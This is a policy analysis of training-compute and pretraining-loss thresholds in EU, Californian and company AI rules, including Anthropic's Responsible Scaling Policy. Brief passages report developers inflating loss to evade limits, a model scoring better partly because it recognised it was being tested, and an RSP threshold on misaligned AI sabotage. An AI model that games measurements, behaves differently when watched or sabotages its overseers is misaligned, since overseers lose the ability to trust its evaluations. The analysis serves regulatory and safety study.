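Synthetic data are training examples written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Under the EU guidelines, a provider that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Generating the samples can take more computation than training on them, even though generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes 6. If a model of the same size writes the samples, generating all 100 takes 200 operations per parameter for every 60 used to train on the best ten.

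When calculating a model's training compute, a provider can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are public. The European Commission reasons that such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, though Epoch calls phi-4 an extreme case.

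In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The guidelines exclude the computation used to train the teacher, but the computation used to produce its outputs for the student seems to count under the general rule. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting only the second when the teacher doesn't change while the student learns.

A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. A student model with 50 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion.

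| What the developer includes | Calculation for the added part | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Also running the teacher | 2 × 1 trillion × 10 trillion | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Also training the teacher | 6 × 1 trillion × 30 trillion | 2 × 10^26 |

The student model is the same in all three rows, but the first total is below the EU's systemic risk threshold, the second is above it, and the third is also above California's threshold.

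There are practical reasons to leave out the teacher's training. A developer that distills another company's closed model usually doesn't know how much compute went into it. And if one teacher has twenty students, counting its training in full for each of them would put even tiny models in the top tier. But developers now distill major models too. Meta, for example, distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume reusing a model can save up to about ten times the compute and adjust the student's total to match, rather than count the teacher's training in full.

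Sources also disagree about whether to count compute used on abandoned work. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends leaving out model versions that the developer discards, because nothing from them goes directly into the final one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises that exclusion and proposes counting all of a project's compute, except for existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. The EU counts discarded samples if the provider used others from the same batch, but does not count failed experiments that only taught the staff something.

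Erben and colleagues advise against any exemption for safety work. Techniques that make a model safer often also make it more capable, so an exemption would lead to disputes over which operations were for safety and which were for capability. The EU guidelines exempt only tests that leave the model unchanged, such as evaluations and simulated attacks.

### Modified and expanded models

When a developer continues to train its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the new computation to the old. If another firm continues the training, the one-third rule applies instead.

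The Commission set this limit as a share of the original compute because larger models take more compute to train on the same amount of text. With a fixed limit, a firm could train a small model on far more new text than a large one before the rule applied. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A firm that exceeds the limit with a systemic risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties of the higher tier.

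The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were likely to reach the one-third threshold. The rule can also leave a gap just below the main threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If a different firm does the same fine-tuning, it uses less than a third of the original compute and does not become a provider. The original developer's total stays at 9 × 10^24, so neither company has to notify the Commission, although the resulting model could be identical. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that the modification had significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks.

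Other proposals would cover smaller changes. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommended that the US count fine-tuning that uses more than 15%. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, that fixed compute threshold equals the 15% limit, while the EU's limit would be more than twice as high.

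Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train the larger version. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The EU guidelines, published later, require providers to count the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build on, but do not adjust for the saving. If a starting model and its expansion took 9 × 10^24 FLOP together, the total would be below the EU threshold, although training the same model from scratch might have taken between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

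Under the guidelines, the training compute of a merged model is the sum of its components' compute, so merging ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues had proposed counting only the largest component's compute, which would give 10^25, but they conceded that a developer could exploit this by merging one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

### Computation at the time of use

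A model also needs computation to answer questions, at about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses roughly 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If the user lets it reason for a million tokens first, it uses about a thousand times as many operations and may give a much better answer, but its training compute stays the same.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, the rescinded US order and the UK's non-statutory approach and found that none of them attaches any obligation to the computation a model uses when answering. A developer could therefore train a smaller model, stay below the threshold and make up some of the difference in performance by letting the model work longer on each task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace about a hundredfold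 increase in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP could sometimes match one trained on 10^26. They recommend that regulators take computation per answer into account.

Adding inference compute to the training total would work poorly because a model could cross the EU threshold just by being popular. The model above would use 10^25 operations to write 50 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. The amount of inference compute available for a single task would be a better measure, but the developer can't fix that amount in advance for an open-weight model, which people run on their own machines. The figure also wouldn't exist before training, when the EU asks for the first notification.

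### Who can check the figure

In the EU, the provider must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, track the compute actually used throughout the model's life. A notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain the method, and the AI Office can request supporting documentation. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

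Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the UK and the rescinded US order all relied on companies' own reports of training compute, and that none had set up a technical way to verify them. Erben and colleagues recommend asking developers for both estimates, one from parameters and tokens and one from chips and hours. A large gap between them would give the regulator a reason to investigate. Comparing the estimates would expose mistakes and careless misreporting, but a developer that wanted to mislead could adjust both sets of inputs.

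Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, since their billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates this method as usable now. It does not cover companies that train on their own hardware, and if a developer splits a run among several providers, each provider's records show only part of it. Erben and colleagues also doubt that the EU Act gives regulators clear authority to demand the data. Meters built into chips could cover both cases, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough chips to have them.

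Training compute figures are approximate even when developers report them honestly. The EU accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, so a model reported at about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

Outside estimates are less precise. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some inputs. An error of that size would not change the EU tier of either worked example, since doubling DeepSeek-V3's figure leaves it below 10^25 and halving Llama's leaves it above. It could change the tier of any model with an estimate between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The error may be larger for closed models, because outsiders may have to guess the parameter count, the token count and the hardware, and utilisation alone can vary by a factor of three.

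An outside estimate can also be accurate and still differ from the legal total. Epoch AI's estimates include pre-training and later training but leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. If Epoch AI correctly estimated a model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer had used another quarter of that amount to generate private training data, the total under the EU guidelines would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

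## How well compute and pretraining loss track general capability

An accurate compute figure only helps a regulator if models that took more compute to train are more capable. Within one developer's series of models, the link is strong enough that companies plan their most expensive training runs around it. The link is much weaker between developers and across years, mainly because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute.

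### Scaling laws

Researchers usually study the link through loss, which they can measure on any language model that assigns probabilities to text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in a text, then averaging the results. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77, or a perplexity of 2.15.

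A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, that predicts loss from the resources a developer puts in. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first two authors, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, later co-founded Anthropic, found that loss falls as a small power of compute, provided the developer divides the compute well between model size and data:

loss = constant ÷ compute^0.05

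Ten times the compute divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which lowers it by 11%. Lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute. California's compute threshold for frontier models is a thousand times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, a difference that lowers loss by 29% under this formula. Loss can't keep falling toward zero, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so later versions of the formula include a minimum loss.

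A scaling law holds for a single training recipe, meaning one combination of model design, data mixture and training methods. A developer can train a few small models, fit a curve to their losses, and predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. As long as the recipe stays the same, models trained with more compute reach lower loss.

Loss is still only a step towards capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related compute directly to a capability score, which they built from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted a straight line:

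capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much the score rises when compute is multiplied, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k required models that differed in compute and little else. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score.

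On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A developer would need roughly 500 times GPT-4's compute to close that gap without changing the training recipe.

The slope also differed between the families, with ten times the compute adding 0.46 in LLaMA 2 but only 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

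Better algorithms raise b, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated this effect by taking k from the Llama families and calculating b for the other models with known compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k = 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year overall on this scale. Better algorithms would have produced a little over half of that gain even if training compute had stayed constant.

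The sixfold figure is very uncertain, largely because k is. The estimate is fivefold using the LLaMA family, fourfold using LLaMA 2 and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues trusted the LLaMA 3.1 result least but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

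| Yearly gain | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10^26 FLOP now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (LLaMA 2) | 20 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6 times (average) | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 20 times (LLaMA 3.1) | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^22 |

At the central rate, a level of capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take less than 10^25 in a little over 15 months. A capability that first appears in models above California's threshold could then appear in models below the EU's, even if neither law changes.

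Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold over time, but the table shows how hard that formula would be to write. After three years, a threshold that fell twentyfold a year would be 125 times lower than one that fell fourfold a year. A legislature that picked the wrong rate could exempt dangerous models or put the strictest duties on thousands of ordinary ones.

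The rate may depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every size because they lacked the data to test anything else. If Davidson is right, small training runs gain capability more slowly than the table implies, and a fixed compute threshold stays useful somewhat longer.

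### What Anthropic disclosed about its own models

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some used far less. The disclosure is based on Anthropic's own records and is consistent with these estimates. McCandlish, who announced it with Kaplan, said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

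Kaplan went further, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 机器之心. He thinks a developer that put no limit on its own pace of research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single model, but also that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. Both can be true because a laboratory also uses compute to test ideas on experimental models, most of which it throws away, and the ideas that work reduce the compute needed for the final run. The EU's counting rules leave out failed experiments, so a company could use enormous amounts of compute on research and still report a modest figure for each model it sells.

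The disclosure gives no figure for any individual model. If Anthropic had released ten models, the statement would fit six trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP and four on 3 × 10^26, or nine trained on 2 × 10^25 and one on 1.2 × 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the wording allows the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that some of the mid-sized Opus models used less. If both are true, California's threshold would still cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss some of the next strongest.

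That reading has limits because Anthropic included models that "pushed the frontier of capabilities" among those below the line. So at least some of its releases were the best available at something yet fell outside California's definition. Anthropic also didn't explain in the statement how it counted the operations used to generate synthetic data or train a distilled model's teacher, and that choice can change a total by a factor of ten or more.

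McCandlish concluded that a law with only a 10^26 compute threshold can miss strong models. IT之家 reports his view that this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has argued for 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models, which suggests that some fall between the two thresholds. He also expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, but he can't be sure, since the laboratories keep their training figures secret from one another.

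If he is right about efficiency, compute is a misleading measure of capability across companies as well as over time. Two developers could train equally capable models in the same month, one above a compute threshold and one below it, and the developer with the better algorithms would have the lighter duties.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

Before the disclosure, the main worry about fixed thresholds was that they would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how training compute would grow and how developers would divide it among models. By the end of 2028, they expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, each with 90% confidence. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

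They compared this with a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. That threshold would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, because it rises with the largest runs.

The forecast still has two years to run. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that many more models were about to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which fits the forecast well. At 10^26, the evidence suggests fewer models than forecast, since one leading developer kept most of a year's releases below that level. An exact count is impossible while companies keep their compute figures private.

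Even a correct forecast of the count would not show whether the threshold is too strict. If better algorithms let developers reach the frontier with smaller runs, fewer models will cross 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expected, but more models will have the abilities that once required 10^26. A regulator who watched only the count would think the problem was shrinking. The moving threshold has a similar weakness because it is tied to the largest training run, which may not produce the most capable model.

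### The case for pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a way around some of these problems. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross them until people have better ways to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing, according to the passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The proposal is meant to slow development at certain points, but it has the form of a risk tier because a model whose loss is below an agreed number faces restrictions that other models don't.

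Loss has a clear advantage over compute because a loss threshold does not go out of date as pretraining methods improve. If a developer finds an algorithm that gets the same result from a sixth of the compute, the compute figure falls but the model's loss stays the same. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said in a personal capacity that loss is "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

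机器之心 reports that Pachocki gave other reasons. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and does not hit a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do. It might signal new abilities before anyone has written a test for them. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is itself risky.

OpenAI's figures show how soon such a limit could start to matter. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's test text, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has 0.732. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range in February or March 2027 at the faster rate, and in 2028 or 2029 at the slower one.

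Whether loss keeps falling at the faster rate depends on why it sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should slow. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

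Anthropic's loss curve gives gw's explanation some support. The loss of its released models fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.024 a year from then until November 2026. That acceleration is modest compared with OpenAI's, which was sevenfold, although the two companies test on different text. A difference like this would arise if one developer were catching up after a slow period.

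### Improvements that loss does not show

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. The most important is that loss doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds.

He supported this with OpenAI's own models. The table combines the losses and index scores from his article, as reported by 机器之心, with the earlier scores from Ho and colleagues. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, gives the same index scores for the first four models.

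| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index | Score from Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | not scored |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The difference comes from reinforcement learning and from letting the model reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

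Anthropic calculated these index scores using its own version of Epoch AI's index, and it has a stake in the argument. But Ho and colleagues ranked the same four models in the same order a year earlier, using a closely related method and their own collection of test results. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

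Capability can keep rising for years while pretraining loss stays nearly flat. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of capability began to rise faster during the same period. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, whose scores jumped and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A regulator who relied on pretraining loss would have missed this acceleration.

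Epoch AI adds that the three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Progress on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not speed up. Loss may therefore be a better guide to abilities that reinforcement learning has not yet reached.

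Compute would not have predicted capability much better than loss in these examples. If the reinforcement learning that turned GPT-4o into o1 added about a fifth to its training compute, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the formula from Ho and colleagues would predict a gain of 0.03. The actual gap between GPT-4o and o1 is 0.51. Ranking by compute would probably also have put GPT-4.5 above o3, because GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against using loss alone, but much weaker evidence for preferring compute.

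Loss tracks general capability well when the differences between models are large. Across all five OpenAI models in the table, the correlation between loss and Anthropic's index is −0.88, where −1 would be a perfect match, but it is close to zero without GPT-6.2 Astra. Across ten Claude models, including three unreleased ones, the correlation is −0.98, although reinforcement learning was improving over the same years and probably explains part of it.

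A threshold has to separate models that are close together, and the Claude figures are also unreliable for such models. An unreleased model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). Loss can distinguish a 2023 model from a 2026 one, which is easy to do without it, but it can rank two models from about the same time in the wrong order.

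### Comparing loss between laboratories

A shared limit on pretraining loss requires figures that are comparable across developers, and the published ones aren't. OpenAI's latest figures are around 0.75 and Anthropic's are around 0.23, but this gap doesn't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well.

Pretraining loss is hard to compare across developers partly because it is an average per token, and each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give a page the same overall probability, with a total loss of 120. If one model's tokenizer cuts the page into 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 150, their losses are 1.2 and 0.8, although they predict the page equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first.

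The arithmetic is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Several OpenAI researchers replied to Davidmanheim's point that an adjustment would not be hard.

The choice of test text is harder to settle. OpenAI's test text is code that other companies can't see. A model trained on more code, or on code in a similar style, would do better on it without being more capable in general. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily put together a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Someone would still have to decide how much of it should be code, scientific papers or conversation, and each mixture would favour some developers.

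Pachocki acknowledges that losses are hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues report three other weaknesses he names: loss does not reflect advances made after pretraining, it has no direct connection to tests that a developer could act on, and nobody knows how low it can go. Not knowing the minimum makes it hard to set a limit, because a drop of 0.02 may mean more now than it did in 2023 if loss is approaching the point where only the data's inherent unpredictability remains.

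### Making a model's loss look worse

Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to want a high one, which is easy to arrange. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one such token in the test makes its loss infinite.

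A subtler version would be much harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a probability of one in ten billion to a kind of token that makes up a thousandth of the test text. Each of those tokens has a loss of 23, which raises the average loss by about 0.022. That increase equals a year of OpenAI's progress at its pace until early 2026, but it would barely affect the model's usefulness if nobody needs that kind of token.

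Kaplan describes less artificial methods that can worsen the pretraining loss without weakening the finished model. Developers usually make each update smaller towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could also add other training goals, or switch to a design that does not predict one token after another. Some of these changes have legitimate uses, so an inspector could not treat them as proof of cheating.

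Developers also lose almost nothing by making a model's pretraining loss look worse, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan contrasts this with an index of finished models, on which a developer could get a low score only by selling a worse product or lying about its results. Developers can hide abilities from tests too, but they give up something valuable if they withhold those abilities from customers.

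Davidmanheim partly disagrees. He accepts that a developer could sabotage its loss on a particular dataset, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other available measures. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would catch flagrant cases by reading the training code and data and by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden ability. They are less sure about a developer that changes its training goal for ordinary reasons and ends up with a higher loss. An auditor would need deep access to the company to distinguish this from sabotage. Compute has an advantage here because cloud billing records are outside the developer's control.

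### Moving the effort to reinforcement learning

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would change how developers build models. They could stop at a smaller pretrained model and put far more effort into reinforcement learning. The limit would then encourage developers to move work to a stage that pretraining loss does not measure.

He thinks this could make models less safe. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and used an automated audit to score how often each one behaved against its developers' intentions, where lower is better. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan attributes this to stronger pretrained models learning more general lessons from safety training. Heavy reinforcement learning, by contrast, can amplify a mistake in any of the thousands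 of exercises Anthropic uses, and 凤凰网科技 reports that flawed exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Four models are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so part of its good score may reflect better behaviour during tests. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also concedes to OpenAI that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. It remains unsettled which danger is greater. The question matters less for an ordinary tier, where a lower loss would bring extra duties, than for a limit that stops development altogether.

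Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit despite all this. They argue that it would slow the growth of capability and that developers could correct its rules as problems appeared. Their main reservation is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, and would have unused improvements ready if it were lifted or broken. That problem comes from limiting training. If a law used loss only to decide which models need testing and better security, developers could keep using their improvements, and a drop in loss would bring the next model into the tier even if it took no more compute to train than the last.

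## How AI companies assign their own models to tiers

A developer knows far more about its own model than any regulator does, because it holds the training records and test results and its staff often use the model long before the public can. Company tiers could therefore draw on much more than compute or loss. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) finds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set capability thresholds and require stronger security and tighter controls on use for a model that reaches one. Companies can apply such rules quickly, but Toh and Jain note that nobody independent verifies the result.

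Outsiders can trace how Anthropic assigns its tiers, from the written rule to the decision, more fully than is usual. The company has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and in 2026 it gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data about its research.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets these thresholds:

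| Threshold | What the AI could do | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | None |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon | None |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | None |
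| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Cost within five times that of the staff, or double the earlier rate of progress |

No threshold mentions training compute, parameter count or a score on a named benchmark. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff have to make the argument each time.

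Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for its verdict on misalignment with eight claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Readers can dispute any of these claims, but they can't recompute the verdict from a set of scores.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A model that could break into most company networks would not enter a higher tier for that reason alone, although the skill could count towards its capacity for sabotage. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most. Separate compliance documents deal with legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, which includes cyberattacks.

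### Who decides, and what follows

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the models it has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic's policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically, so its staff decide when an extra assessment is due.

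At Anthropic, internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision and report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Both bodies must approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

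Anthropic must get outside review of a report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated research threshold, and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is past the threshold, and so whether outsiders must check its work. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

Reaching a threshold used to have a more definite consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the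 least careful developers would set the pace of development.

For automated research, Anthropic's own plan includes keeping logs of all critical AI development work, testing its models for misalignment and publishing externally reviewed reports. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. But if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety case.

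### From a compute multiple to a calendar

Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to test its models. In June 2024, it ran its full set of evaluations when a model had four times the effective compute of earlier ones. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so models with equal effective compute should perform equally well. A model trained with twice the operations, using algorithms that need half as many for the same result, has four times the effective compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they alone would raise effective compute fourfold in about nine months.

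Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that month, did not reach the multiple, although it solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal programming test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Programming is a large part of AI research, but this gain was not enough to trigger the full evaluations.

Effective compute also depends on how a developer calculates it. Suppose a developer trains a small model on far more text than is efficient, using three times the compute of a larger model to reach the same performance. The small model has three times the effective compute of the larger one if the developer adjusts only for better algorithms, but the same effective compute if the developer infers it from performance. Developers have a commercial reason to train such models, since small models are cheaper to run.

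Other numbers in the early policy also proved hard to apply. One was a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning while models were still well short of danger. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. Another was a three-month deadline for testing, which Anthropic missed by three days in one round. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

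A test written into a policy can go out of date before the policy is next revised. Anthropic's policy set a standard for tests of autonomy, "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", and gave sample tasks. Anthropic replaced the samples with others it considered stronger, then noticed that the rules could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first.

Version 3.4 does not use a compute multiple to decide when to assess a model. Effective compute remains only in an example that explains what doubling the rate of progress means.

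### Why easy tests rule danger out but not in

A quick test has to be easier than the dangerous task, since no responsible company will make a weapon to find out whether its model can help. A model can answer questions about laboratory methods in minutes, while growing and spreading a pathogen would take people months of practical work. A model that gets the questions wrong probably can't guide that work, but even one that answers them all correctly might be unable to help someone whose cultures keep dying.

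Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. All 10 pass an easy test, and so do 30 of the 90 harmless ones. The 60 models that fail can safely go in the low tier. Only 10 of the 40 that pass are dangerous, so a pass is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove danger.

If models improve until all 90 harmless ones also pass, then every model passes and one in ten is dangerous, which the assessor knew before running the test. The test is then saturated, meaning that models score at or near the top and their scores no longer help to tell them apart. This can happen even if the number of dangerous models stays the same.

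Failing a test clears a model only if the testers brought out its full ability. Anthropic's review of its first year found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The August 2026 Risk Report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than Anthropic believes.

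Once a test is saturated, a company can treat the model as dangerous until it has better evidence, run a slower and harder trial, or rely on its own judgement. This choice can determine the model's tier even if the company has learned nothing new about the model.

### Biology: the higher protections stay on

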